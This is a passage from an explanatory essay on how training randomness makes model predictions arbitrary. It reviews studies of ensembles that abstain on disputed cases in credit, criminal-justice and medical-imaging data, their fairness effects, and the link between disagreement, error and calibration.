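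The published error rates and shares of positive predictions are enough to work out the rates as the paper defines them:

| High earners whom the model misses | Single forests | Simple ensembling | Super ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a share of all women | 5.3% | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| As a share of all men | 11.6% | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| As a share of high-earning women | 46% | 46% | 45% |
| As a share of high-earning men | 37% | 29% | 35% |

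By the standard definition, women are worse off, and simple ensembling widens the gap from about 10 points to about 17. Abstaining helps the models avoid mistakes about high-earning men but not about high-earning women. Super ensembling leaves the gap roughly unchanged.

### Mortgages and the claim that most benchmarks are close to fair

Small datasets make models unstable, so Cooper and colleagues also tested the rule on much larger ones. They prepared data on US mortgage applications from 2007 to 2017, which lenders disclose under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, and used the 2017 records for New York (244,107 applications) and Texas (576,978). The models predict whether the lender granted the loan, so a prediction counts as an error when it differs from the lender's decision, which may itself have been unfair.

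For New York, they compared applicants who are Hispanic or Latino with those who are not. With random forests, the reported false-negative figures, for approved applicants whom the model would have refused, were as follows:

| | Single forests | Simple ensembling | Super ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 10.1% | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 9.4% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| Gap in percentage points | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

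Both methods reduce false negatives for both groups, but the gap widens because applicants who are not Hispanic or Latino benefit more. Under simple ensembling, the false negative rate for Hispanic or Latino applicants is one and a half times the other group's. Cooper and colleagues reply that the gap of 0.7 points is an average over thousands of forests, which any single forest may not achieve, while a simple ensemble reliably produces a gap of 1.1 points. Abstention rates were roughly equal between the groups, though high under simple ensembling.

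They conclude from these and their other datasets that almost all the tasks are close to fair once researchers account for arbitrariness, without any method designed to increase fairness. Old Adult is one of two exceptions. They argue that earlier studies found larger gaps because those studies judged fairness from a handful of models, whose error rates for each group can vary widely by chance.

The paper's warning about small numbers of models is convincing. It uses a version of the German Credit data with only 690 people, which is too few to infer much about fairness from one model. Its claim that the gaps are small is weaker, because it relies partly on the same whole-group shares. Measured this way, the gaps in false positives (people wrongly predicted to reoffend) are 1.8 to 3.0 points for logistic regression on COMPAS. Among defendants who did not reoffend, single models wrongly predict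 reoffending for about 29% of non-white defendants and 21% of white defendants. That gap of 8 points becomes about 9 under simple ensembling and 7 under super ensembling.

Heavy abstention can also make a fairness measure uninformative. On the German data, simple ensembles of decision trees abstain on 65% of women and 65% of men. Among the rest, they predict good credit for 99.6% of women and 97.7% of men. False negatives almost disappear for both sexes, but only because the ensembles hardly ever predict bad credit. Most applicants with bad credit who receive a prediction are predicted to have good credit.

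### Who gets no answer

On COMPAS, simple ensembles of random forests abstain equally often on white and non-white defendants. On Old Adult, they abstain on 28.4% of men and 11.2% of women. Super ensembling reduces these rates to 5.4% and 2.0%, which makes the gap much smaller in percentage points but leaves the ratio similar.

Cooper and colleagues call a difference in self-consistency between groups systematic arbitrariness. They measure it with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the difference between the shares of the two groups that fall below a given level of self-consistency, averaged over all possible levels. The distance is 0.127 between men and women on Old Adult and 0.007 between the racial groups on COMPAS.

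When abstention is uneven across groups, they consider it arguably better to leave more of one group's cases to a process without machine learning than to give that group less accurate and more arbitrary predictions. This depends on the other process being better for the people sent to it, which they did not test. They add that large differences in abstention were rare in their experiments.

Abstention rates also differ by income within each sex. The published Old Adult figures imply that simple ensembling abstains on roughly 40% of high earners of either sex, but on about 23% of low-earning men and 7% of low-earning women. If a lender used the prediction to approve loans, high earners would be the most likely to get no answer.

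Abstaining can even reduce accuracy for some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied systems that abstain when a single model's confidence is low, using five image and text datasets in which models rely on misleading cues. In one dataset, models look for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients not yet treated.

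As the systems abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy gained less or lost accuracy. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

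For example, suppose a model is right about 40 of the 100 people in a group, including 10 of the 20 it is unsure about. If it abstains on those 20, it is right about 30 of the remaining 80, so its accuracy falls from 40% to 37.5%. In a group where it starts at 80%, the same abstentions raise its accuracy to 87.5%. Jones and colleagues prove that abstention helps groups that start above 50% accuracy and harms those that start below it, provided the distribution of confidence is symmetric and meets a further condition on its shape.

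Jones and colleagues studied the confidence of one model, not agreement among many, but the Old Adult results fit the pattern. Single forests correctly identify 54% of high-earning women, close to the point where abstention makes no difference, and simple ensembling doesn't change that figure. For high-earning men, ensembling raises it from 63% to 71%. Jones and colleagues also found that abstention improved accuracy in every group if they first trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups, which requires knowing the group of each training example.

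Rosenblatt and Witter tested whether the self-consistency rule and the selective ensemble reduce imbalances between groups. On census income data, self-consistency lowered the error rate from 22% to 19% while answering 89% of cases. The gap between groups in the share of positive predictions was 18 points without abstention and 19 with it. On five of the six fairness measures in their comparison, a method that never abstains did best. They describe this as "directly opposed" to one of Cooper and colleagues' main claims.

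The conflict is smaller than that phrase suggests, because Cooper and colleagues mostly emphasize gaps in errors, and their baseline was already close to fair by their measure. Their tables show that abstention doesn't reliably equalize predictions. On COMPAS, simple ensembles of random forests widen the racial gap in the share predicted to reoffend from 13 to 24 percentage points.

Newer methods build fairness into the decision to abstain. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) present a system that can reject a prediction that seems unfair as well as one that is uncertain. Among the cases the system answers, they report smaller differences between groups in rates of error and favorable decisions.

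*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) addresses small subgroups, which confidence-based abstention affects more heavily. When a subgroup has too few records to settle a prediction, the method relies on the broader groups its members belong to. It abstains only when the evidence rules out every fixed prediction for the subgroup as unfair. A rule based on bootstrap votes can't distinguish these two situations, because a split vote may just mean that the training data contain few similar people.

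### The dispute over selective ensembles

In an appendix, Cooper and colleagues expand on their objection that a slim majority can be reliably known and still be arbitrary. They argue that the binomial vote test only moves the arbitrariness into the rule for combining votes.

They also object to Black and colleagues' definition of the usual label, which they trace to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. He defines a "main prediction" as the label with the lowest average loss when compared with all the models' predictions. This is the majority's label if both kinds of mistake have the same loss, but it can be the minority's if they don't. Suppose approving a borrower who defaults has a loss of 4 and refusing one who would repay has a loss of 1. If 60% of models vote to approve, refusing has an average loss of 0.6 and approving has one of 1.6, so the main prediction is to refuse.

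The objection about costs is a weak one against the selective ensemble itself, which counts each vote equally. The four-to-one cost ratio also justifies the lender's threshold of 0.20, which the models have already applied when they vote, so weighting the votes by cost would count the same costs twice.

The objection to slim majorities is valid for large ensembles. But for any fixed number of models, the p-value and self-consistency both depend only on the size of the majority, so the two rules differ only in how strict they are. With 101 models, the binomial test would also require 87 votes if α were about 5 in 100 trillion.

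The objection about slim majorities also applies to super ensembling, which turns a 60% majority among single models into strong agreement among voters and then gives an answer. Cooper and colleagues could reply that the voters are now bagged ensembles, which do agree. But a defender of selective ensembles can say the same about two ensembles of 1,000 models, which would almost always reach the same decision about applicant B.

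The dispute is about which alternative the lender should compare its decision with. If the lender would otherwise use a single model, the 40% of runs that refuse B show how easily B's decision could have been different, and self-consistency among single models measures this directly. If it would otherwise use a majority vote of 1,000 models, a vote of another 1,000 would almost never change the decision. A lender that still objects to deciding B's case by a 60% vote would have to argue that such a decision wrongs B even when it is repeatable.

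As with the binomial test, chance affects who gets an answer near the cut-off. If 85% of runs would approve someone, two simple ensembles of 101 models will differ on whether to abstain about half the time. Like Black and colleagues, Cooper and colleagues don't count an abstention as a disagreement, so these differences don't reduce the self-consistency they calculate for the ensemble. They use 0.75 only as an illustration and leave the level to the user, who could set it at 1 to require every model to agree.

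## Medical images: predicting only when every model agrees

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch and colleagues tested the strictest setting, in which an ensemble predicts only if all its models give the same label. They used five collections of medical images: breast ultrasounds, blood cells, chest X-rays, retinal scans and abdominal CT scans. In the main experiments, they trained 50 models of each of four network types on each collection, for a total of 1,000 models. Follow-up experiments added two more sizes of one of these networks.

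Every network started with weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Lockfisch and colleagues replaced the last layer, which assigns the label, with a new one that had random initial weights. Only these initial weights differed among the 50 models. The training images, their order and the type of graphics processor stayed the same. The disagreement therefore comes from the seed alone, unlike in Cooper and colleagues' experiments, but the models might disagree more if the seed also changed the order of the data.

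Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, trained a chest X-ray network 50 times from identical initial weights, changing only the order of the training images. In each run, they ranked the test radiographs by predicted probability for each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia. On average, a radiograph's highest and lowest ranks across the 50 runs were 43 percentile points apart. One patient's predicted pneumonia risk was at the 48th percentile in one run and the 95th in another.

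These changes in rank don't always change a decision. The average predicted probability of pneumonia was 1.2%, so a hospital that acted only on probabilities above 50% would seldom make a different decision, while one that used the ranking to decide which X-rays to read first often would. Zech and colleagues also found that averaging ten models reduced the standard deviation, relative to the mean prediction, from 0.543 to 0.169. This is close to the 0.172 expected from averaging ten independent predictions, which divides the standard deviation by the square root of ten.

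### Choosing between the 50 models

For nearly all pairs of models of the same type, Lockfisch and colleagues could not tell the two apart by accuracy. When two models are tested on the same images, only the images that exactly one of them gets right create a difference in accuracy. The breast ultrasounds have two labels, so when two models disagree, exactly one is right. An average pair of ResNet50 models disagreed on about 18 of the 156 test images. One model would have to be right on at least 14 of those 18 for a two-sided test at the 5% level to favor it. That is an accuracy gap of more than six percentage points, so the test could easily miss smaller real differences.

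They also checked whether accuracy varied more across models than chance would explain. For the retinal scans, they simulated 50 models by drawing each one's number of correct answers from a binomial distribution with the real models' average accuracy. The real and simulated accuracies varied by similar amounts on the test images. This check could also miss real differences. Some images are easy for every model, so chance alone should produce less variation than the simulation does.

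A hospital could not reliably solve the problem by keeping the model that scored best on a validation set (images set aside for comparing models), because in most combinations that score didn't predict which models would do best on the test images. The first model, whose seed Lockfisch and colleagues had used to tune the training procedure, was not systematically better than the rest either.

### Coverage, accuracy and stability

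An image is unstable if any two of the 50 models give it different labels. In the revised version of the paper, the share of unstable images ranges from 1.2%, for blood cells with the ConvNeXt network, to 50%, for breast ultrasounds with EfficientNetB2. An earlier version gives 1.8% for blood cells with ConvNeXt and 48% for breast ultrasounds with ResNet50. It also reports how unanimous ensembles performed on those two combinations. Stability here means how often two ensembles agree when both give a label.

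| | Blood cells: coverage | Blood cells: stability | Breast ultrasound: coverage | Breast ultrasound: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 100% | 99.60% | 100% | 88.53% |
| Two models | 99.38% | 99.95% | 87.92% | 98.43% |
| Five models | 98.97% | 100% | 71.34% | 100% |

The five-model ensembles are perfectly stable mostly because they predict only when all five models agree. Even if runs split evenly between two labels on an image, all five models choose the first label only once in 32 tries, and the second just as rarely. Two independent ensembles of five would therefore contradict each other on that image about once in 512 tries. Ensembles of two would do so once in eight.

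An abstention never counts as a disagreement here, as in the studies of selective ensembles and self-consistency. Lockfisch and colleagues warn that this can make the results look too good. On the breast ultrasounds, the coverage of five-model ensembles had a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points, or about six patients, so the seeds still partly determine which patients a doctor has to examine.

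Accuracy improves on the images that the ensemble labels. For every 1,000 images, the reported averages work out as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, one model | 992 | 8 | 0 |
| Blood cells, two models | 990 | 6 | 4 |
| Breast ultrasound, one model | 839 | 161 | 0 |
| Breast ultrasound, two models | 785 | 106 | 109 |
| Breast ultrasound, six models | 696 | 57 | 247 |

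Six models disagree on 247 of the breast ultrasound images, so no prediction is made for them. A single model would classify about 104 of these incorrectly and 143 correctly. Requiring unanimity is therefore a useful way to find likely mistakes, but a doctor would have to examine a quarter of the patients. All six models make the remaining 57 errors.

With six models, accuracy on the breast ultrasounds they labeled was 92.4%, about the same as the best of the 50 single models achieved on every image. But a hospital couldn't have known in advance which single model would be best. Reported coverage was also higher with six models (75.3%) than with five (71.3%), although adding a model to an ensemble that requires unanimity can never raise its coverage. The two figures probably come from different random draws of models, which matter a lot on this dataset because single ResNet50 models ranged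 in accuracy from 74.4% to 92.2%. Because the models differ so much in accuracy, some of their disagreements are not arbitrary.

Five-model ensembles were nearly perfectly stable except on breast ultrasound, where some ensembles of EfficientNetB0, the smallest network, were less stable despite high accuracy.

### Errors that every model makes

The chest X-rays show the rule's main limit, which is that models can all agree on an image and be wrong. Each model predicts whether an X-ray shows each of five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. If a model were right about each condition 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all five right on only 59% of X-rays. The other 49 models start from the same pretrained weights and are trained on the same images, so they may well make many of the same mistakes.

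The training labels are one possible source of shared mistakes. Some X-rays in the collection have uncertain labels, which Lockfisch and colleagues converted to "yes" for three of the five conditions and "no" for the other two. If this conversion is wrong for some patients, all 50 models learn from the same wrong labels, so changing the seed cannot reveal the problem.

The paper's measure of agreement on X-rays makes this harder to see. In the earlier version of the paper, two models agree on an X-ray only if both get all five conditions right, so two models that make the same mistake count as disagreeing. A hospital can't use this definition to decide when to abstain, because it doesn't know the right answer when the X-ray arrives. It can only check whether the models' answers match.

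Lockfisch and colleagues also conclude from the blood cell images that the models' errors are correlated, meaning that the models tend to fail on the same images. EfficientNetB2 models were right about 99.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, at least one of five models would have been wrong on about 4.5% of images, and at least one of 50 on about 36%. Instead, the five models disagreed on 1.3% of images and the 50 models on 3.1%.

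Even models that differ in more than their seed fail together. In *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs* (2026), four vision-language models, which take both images and text, all missed the lung nodule in 50.5% of cases. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened in 38.4% of cases. Adding visual prompts to the scans reduced the shared misses to between 3% and 5%. Voting among the original answers could not have achieved this reduction.

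Agreement can be especially unreliable on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compares eight language-model candidates' answers to written medical questions. On three sets of questions, unanimous answers were wrong 13.4% to 22.3% of the time. On a fourth set, at the frontier of expert knowledge, all eight agreed on 29% of questions, and 79% of those answers were wrong. These figures don't apply to images or to changes of seed, but they show that high agreement on easy cases is a poor guide to hard ones.

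A hospital needs some other check to find shared errors. *Unanimously Wrong* reports one in which researchers asked the question again and supplied evidence against the unanimous answer. The candidates abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. The check therefore provides some information about mistakes, but it leaves at least 73% of the wrong answers in place.

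### Adding models makes unanimity harder to reach

With unanimity, each extra model can turn a prediction into an abstention but never the reverse. If a share p of runs gives an image one of two labels, n models all agree with probability

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

The binomial vote test, which asks whether a fair coin would often split as evenly as the models did, behaves in the opposite way. For an image on which 90% of runs agree, the two rules give a label this often:

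| Models | Unanimity | Binomial test at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | never |
| 5 | 59% | never |
| 10 | 35% | 74% |
| 20 | 12% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.5% | over 99.9% |

On the blood cell images, unanimous ensembles of EfficientNetB2 abstained more often as models were added, from 1.3% of images with 5 models to 3.1% with 50. On images of colorectal tissue, Black and colleagues found that selective ensembles abstained less often as models were added, from 3.2% with 10 models to 2.3% with 15 and 1.9% with 20.

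Requiring unanimity thus has the same weakness as using a minimum-to-maximum spread, because a hospital that trains more models sends more patients to a doctor. Also, if one training run in 50 goes badly, that model's mistakes alone can make the ensemble abstain on images that the other 49 models label correctly.

Lockfisch and colleagues call their unanimity rule intentionally naive and suggest that a rule like the binomial test may work better in practice. They also tried requiring only 80% or 90% of the models to agree. Small ensembles behaved much as they did under unanimity, partly because a 90% threshold still requires every model to agree when there are nine or fewer. In larger ensembles, the share of withheld images levelled off or fell.

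Predictions are less accurate when only 80% of the models have to agree than when all of them do. On the retinal scans, two types of network were about as accurate as the best single model under the 80% rule, and considerably more accurate when all the models had to agree. On the breast ultrasounds, the 80% rule was no more accurate than the best single model, and sometimes less, even though that model labeled every image.

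Unanimity is practical for a hospital that can run only two to five models. With twenty or more, a fixed share such as 90% makes more sense because, unlike unanimity, it doesn't become stricter as the hospital adds models.

### Larger models disagree less only when they are more accurate

Lockfisch and colleagues compared three sizes of the EfficientNet network, with 5.3 million, 9.2 million and 19.5 million adjustable weights. Runs of the larger versions did not disagree more on any of the four datasets in this comparison, apart from one slight exception on the CT scans, even though a larger network has more ways to fit the same training images.

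On the retinal scans and breast ultrasounds, larger networks were more accurate and their runs agreed more. On the blood cells, even the smallest network was highly accurate, and size made little difference to accuracy or agreement. On the abdominal CT scans, the middle-sized network was less accurate than the other two, and its runs agreed slightly less. Lockfisch and colleagues conclude that size affects agreement mainly through its effect on accuracy.

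This relationship is partly arithmetic, because two models can disagree on an image only if at least one is wrong. Two models that are each right 99% of the time can therefore disagree on at most 2% of images, while two that are each right 84% of the time could disagree on up to 32%. A hospital that buys a larger but no more accurate network should not expect fewer disputed images, though three sizes of one network are weak evidence for a general rule.

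### What happens to the withheld images

Lockfisch and colleagues recommend that clinicians review the images on which models disagree. They did not measure what doctors would decide about them, or whether patients' outcomes would improve. They also leave open whether the disputed images have anything in common. If the models disagree because a scan is blurred, for example, a doctor may read it no better than the models did, and the patient may need a new scan.

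Doctors' readings vary too. Zech and colleagues cite a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which radiologists disagreed with a colleague's reading of abdominal and pelvic CT scans 30% of the time, and with their own earlier reading 25% of the time. Deferring a case because the diagnosis varies with the seed may therefore still leave some patients with a diagnosis that depends on which doctor reads the scan and when.

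## Repeated training on CIFAR-10: whether disagreement says more than low confidence

The voting and unanimity rules require several trained models. A lender or hospital could instead train one model and abstain whenever its predicted probability is close to the decision threshold. Training more models is worthwhile only if their disagreement provides information that one model's predicted probability doesn't. Much of the evidence on this comes from CIFAR-10, where training is fast enough to repeat thousands of times.

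### Two runs disagree about as often as one run is wrong

Summers and Dinneen's networks mislabeled about 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and two of them disagreed on about 10.7%. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found a similar match between error and disagreement rates across many network designs and three image collections. The match is surprising because two networks that are each wrong on 10% of images could disagree on anywhere from 0%, if they made identical mistakes, to 20%, if they were never wrong about the same image.

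Nakkiran and Bansal had reported the match in 2020 for pairs of networks trained on separate data. Jiang and colleagues found that it nearly holds when only the seed differs. These are their averages for 100 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| What differs between the two runs | One run is wrong | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the data | 33.5% | 30.2% |
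| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by a kind of calibration that concerns votes. Training is class-wise calibrated if, among the cases where a share q of runs choose a label, that label is right for a share q of them. Suppose there are 100 images with two possible labels, 70% of runs vote for label A on each image, and A is right for 70 of the images. Two quantities then turn out to be equal:

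- **Disagreement:** one run votes for A and the other for B, in either order, with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.
- **Expected error of one run:** 30% of runs are wrong on the 70 images where A is right, and 70% are wrong on the other 30, which gives 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

Error and disagreement both equal 2q(1 − q) for any q, so they also match over the whole collection. Jiang and colleagues extend the proof to more than two labels and show that the gap between error and disagreement can't exceed a measure of how miscalibrated the votes are.

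The equality holds only on average across images. In the example, a run is wrong 30% of the time if an image's true label is A and 70% of the time if it is B, so no single image has an expected error of 42%. The disagreement rate also overstates the error of an ensemble, because a majority vote would be wrong on only 30 of the 100 images.

A second run may even be unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues point out that the same proof applies to a single network with calibrated probabilities. If such a network gives label A a probability of 0.7 and label B a probability of 0.3, two labels drawn at random with those probabilities disagree 42% of the time, and each is wrong 42% of the time. The network's confidence is then as informative about likely errors as the vote is. In practice, single networks are often overconfident, while groups of networks trained with different seeds tend to be better calibrated.

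### Where the equality fails

The equality fails badly on some credit data. In Black and colleagues' experiments on Taiwanese Credit, pairs of networks disagreed on an average of at most 8.2% of applicants, but a majority vote of 20 networks still misclassified 17.8%. Default depends partly on events after the application, such as losing a job. Every run lacks that information, so the networks can agree on a prediction that turns out to be wrong.

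When the threshold isn't 0.5, the share of runs voting for an outcome also need not match how often that outcome occurs, even if the credences are calibrated. About 40% of the lender's runs refuse applicant B, but if B's mean credence of 0.19 is calibrated, only 19% of applicants like B will default. All the runs approve applicant A, and 19% of applicants like A will default too.

The equality between error and disagreement may also fail on unfamiliar data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture, such as photographs or sketches, and tested them on others. When the networks started from pretrained weights, error and disagreement roughly matched for most combinations of styles. They did not match when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

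In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) found that calibration can worsen as disagreement rises, which is when a developer most needs an estimate of the error rate. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, which the developer could use to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say their theory doesn't predict when calibration will hold.

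### Almost every seed is equally accurate

If votes on CIFAR-10 are close to calibrated, disagreement reflects uncertainty about the labels. Disagreement could also mean that some seeds produce better networks than others, in which case a developer should look for the best seed. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested whether some seeds are better by training a small network 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. The longest runs went through the training images 64 times.

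The 64-pass runs had an average accuracy of about 94.4% on the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their apparent advantage was almost entirely luck. Lockfisch and colleagues had the same problem with their medical models.

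To estimate how much the runs differ in accuracy over all images of this kind, Jordan subtracts the variance that luck alone would produce. If εᵢ is the share of runs that mislabel image i, and n is the number of test images, the estimate is

n/(n − 1) × [variance of test-set error − (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

The second term in the brackets is the variance that would result if a run's mistakes on different images were independent. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.145 points, which accounts for nearly all of the observed 0.149. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.033 points over the whole distribution of images, which corresponds to about a twentieth of the variance on the test set.

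Jordan also proves that calibrated votes make variation on a test set unavoidable. Consider again the images on which 70% of runs vote for A. Whether a run is wrong about one of them has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3, which is half the expected error of 0.42. If err is the average error rate, then with two labels the expected variance on a test set of n cases is

err/(2n) + (1 − 1/n) × (variance of accuracy over the whole distribution)

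The last term is usually tiny, so a developer can drop it and predict the variance from a single error rate as err/(2n), where n is the number of test cases. With 10% error and 10,000 test cases, the predicted standard deviation is the square root of 0.1/20,000, or about 0.22 percentage points. Jordan tested this shorter formula on 511 two-label tasks made by dividing CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups, and it explained 99.6% of the differences in spread between tasks.

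A good model doesn't have to vary with the seed. A deterministic logistic regression gives the same answer on every run, even when it is wrong, so its votes aren't calibrated as the theorem assumes. Its predicted probabilities can still be well calibrated.

Some training procedures do produce better models on some runs than on others. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether one sentence paraphrases another. The estimated standard deviation of accuracy over the whole data distribution was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for BERT-Large, which is about 100 times the variance. With a procedure this unstable, some disagreement comes from runs that went badly, and the developer should discard those runs or fix the training before using disagreement to identify hard cases.

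Differences between seeds also grow when the test data are unlike the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs. Their accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 0.034 points over the whole distribution of similar photographs, compared with 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. If a hospital chooses between two runs that were equally accurate on the original test images, one may therefore be more accurate than the other on images from a new scanner.

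### A harmless average and an arbitrary case

The subtitle of the paper's first version, *Calibrated Chaos* (Jordan, 2023), calls variance between runs "harmless and inevitable", but the final title drops "harmless". According to the first version, the variance is harmless, except on shifted data, because every trained network performs almost equally well on the main distribution.

This is well supported as a claim about overall accuracy, but it doesn't apply to individual cases. In Jordan's example, 36.2% of runs labeled one test image correctly and 60.7% labeled another correctly. Pairs of runs trained for 128 passes disagreed on an average of 5.19% of images. At that rate, a lender deciding on 10,000 applicants would reverse about 519 decisions by changing the seed, while its error rate would stay almost the same.

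The two images also show why a lender can't solve this by finding a seed that handles hard cases well. If mistakes on them were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.8% did. Only five pairs of images in the test set deviated from independence by more than two percentage points. A run that gets one hard image right is hardly more likely to get another right, so different seeds make roughly the same number of mistakes but on different cases. Whether that wrongs the people affected is a moral question, and we can't answer it from accuracy figures.

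Measures more detailed than accuracy can miss the same problem. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) compares the distributions of scores that different runs produce over a test set, which can reveal differences between models with equal accuracy. But if two models differed only in having two applicants' scores swapped, the test would find no difference between the distributions, even if the decisions for both applicants had changed.

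### Confident predictions can still change

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, found that retraining a neural network without one person's record can change its predictions, including some made with high confidence. This affected up to 7% of the data, and neither larger datasets nor higher test accuracy consistently reduced the problem. The high-confidence cases are exceptions to the idea that only uncertain predictions should change from run to run, which is the simplest argument for using one model's confidence.

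In one illustration, they trained a network on points with random labels and then removed a single point. The boundary between the two labels stayed almost the same near that point but moved farther away from it. A credit decision about one applicant could therefore depend on whether the training data included someone with a very different record.

The experiments changed a record rather than the seed. Changing the seed probably has a similar effect, because Summers and Dinneen produced nearly the full amount of disagreement by changing one initial weight by the smallest amount a computer allows. However, the 7% covers predictions at every level of confidence, so it doesn't show how often confident predictions change.

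Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability*, compared confidence and disagreement on nine credit-related datasets. Cavus used software to train up to 20 models on each dataset, including neural networks, logistic regressions and several kinds of tree-based model. Cavus kept the models whose ability to rank cases was within 5% of the best model's, then measured how many of them disagreed with the best model about each person. The decision threshold was 0.5, and a model's confidence was the probability it gave to its predicted label.

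When average confidence was above 0.90, the models almost never disagreed. Near the threshold, 50% to 80% of the other models disagreed with the best model. The definition of confidence doesn't guarantee this pattern. If one model gave a 0.95 probability of default and another gave 0.05, both would be 95% confident in opposite predictions. Such cases were rare in these datasets.

They are weaker evidence that a lender needs only one model. Cavus averaged confidence over all the models, so if one model had high confidence and the rest had low confidence, the average would still be low. A lender with only the high-confidence model would miss this. The models also used different algorithms with fixed seeds, so their disagreement rates don't estimate how often models that differ only in their seed would disagree.

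Disagreement was more common for people with the rarer outcome in each dataset, averaging 13.8% compared with 6.2% for everyone else. Average confidence was also lower for them, at 0.81 compared with 0.91, so at least some of the difference in disagreement is probably because the credences for them are closer to the threshold.

### Recalibrating can reduce or increase disagreement

A lender that relies on a model's credences needs them to be calibrated. Developers usually calibrate them after training by holding back some records, comparing the model's credences with what happened to those borrowers, and fitting a correction. Cavus tested three types of correction. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, beta calibration fits a more flexible curve with three, and isotonic regression fits any series of rising steps.

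Each correction changes which people fall above the threshold, so it also changes how often models disagree. On five datasets where the predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated, all three corrections reduced disagreement. In the overall averages, disagreement about people with the rarer outcome fell from 13.8% to 8.4% with Platt scaling, 9.2% with beta calibration and 9.8% with isotonic regression.

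Recalibration increased both calibration error and disagreement on two small datasets, German Credit and a set of 1,319 credit-card records, where Cavus describes the original models as already well calibrated. Cavus calls this the over-calibration paradox. Each correction was fitted on only 200 to 264 held-back records, and Cavus conjectures that flexible methods fitted chance patterns in them. Because each model had its own correction, chance could move the models' decisions in different directions. Two small datasets are weak evidence for the paper's claim that this is a fundamental vulnerability, but they are a good reason to measure disagreement again after recalibrating.

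*Rashomon Capacity* (2022) reports that Platt scaling, a calibration method, slightly reduced disagreement among decision trees and slightly increased it among random forests on some datasets. It also explains why calibration can't guarantee consistent decisions. Calibration is an average over many people, so equally calibrated models can give the same person very different probabilities.

Suppose, for example, that the lender has four groups of 100 applicants. One model uses income and the other uses length of employment:

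| Group | Applicants who default | Income model | Employment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income, longer employment | 0 of 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Higher income, shorter employment | 20 of 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Lower income, longer employment | 20 of 100 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Lower income, shorter employment | 40 of 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. Of the 200 applicants to whom the income model gives 0.10, 20 default, and of the 200 to whom it gives 0.30, 60 default. The same is true of the employment model. With a threshold of 0.20, they disagree on half of the applicants.

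Each model's credence is exactly 0.10 away from the threshold for every applicant, so closeness to the threshold can't identify the disputed applicants. Comparing the predictions of both models can, but so can averaging their credences, because the average is 0.20 for both disputed groups. The average credence may therefore already contain much of the information that disagreement adds to one model's credence. Different seeds are unlikely to divide the features this neatly, though Black and colleagues' runs on German Credit did rely on largely different features.

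### More accurate, or better at abstaining

An ensemble that abstains will often make fewer mistakes than a single model that abstains, even if disagreement is useless for choosing the cases, because averaging makes the ensemble more accurate before it abstains on anything. When Jordan trained CIFAR-10 networks without the usual random changes to the images, single runs averaged about 87.5% accuracy, and a large ensemble of them reached 91.2%. In a fair comparison, the system would always use the same ensemble's predictions and abstain on the same share of cases. The only difference would be whether it chose those cases by the average credence or by the spread of credences across runs.

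Disagreement may be more useful when the data have changed. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) studied systems that rank items, such as film recommenders, and act only when a confidence score is high enough. Raising the cut-off never reduces accuracy if decisions in any confidence band below a cut-off are, on average, no more accurate than those above it. A lender could use past applications to check whether cross-seed agreement meets this condition. If votes between two labels are calibrated, the condition holds because a 90% majority is right more often than a 70% majority.

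Doku tested confidence scores on film ratings after viewers' tastes had changed. A score based on the number of past ratings broke the condition three times, as often as abstaining at random. Scores based on ensemble disagreement or on how recent the ratings were broke it once or twice. These scores did better, but the counts are small, and the comparison is with the number of ratings, not a single model's credence. Doku also cites a large 2019 evaluation by Ovadia and colleagues in which ensembles were often among the most reliable methods when the data had changed. Neither result shows how much of the benefit comes from disagreement and how much from a more accurate average.

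### When one credence is enough

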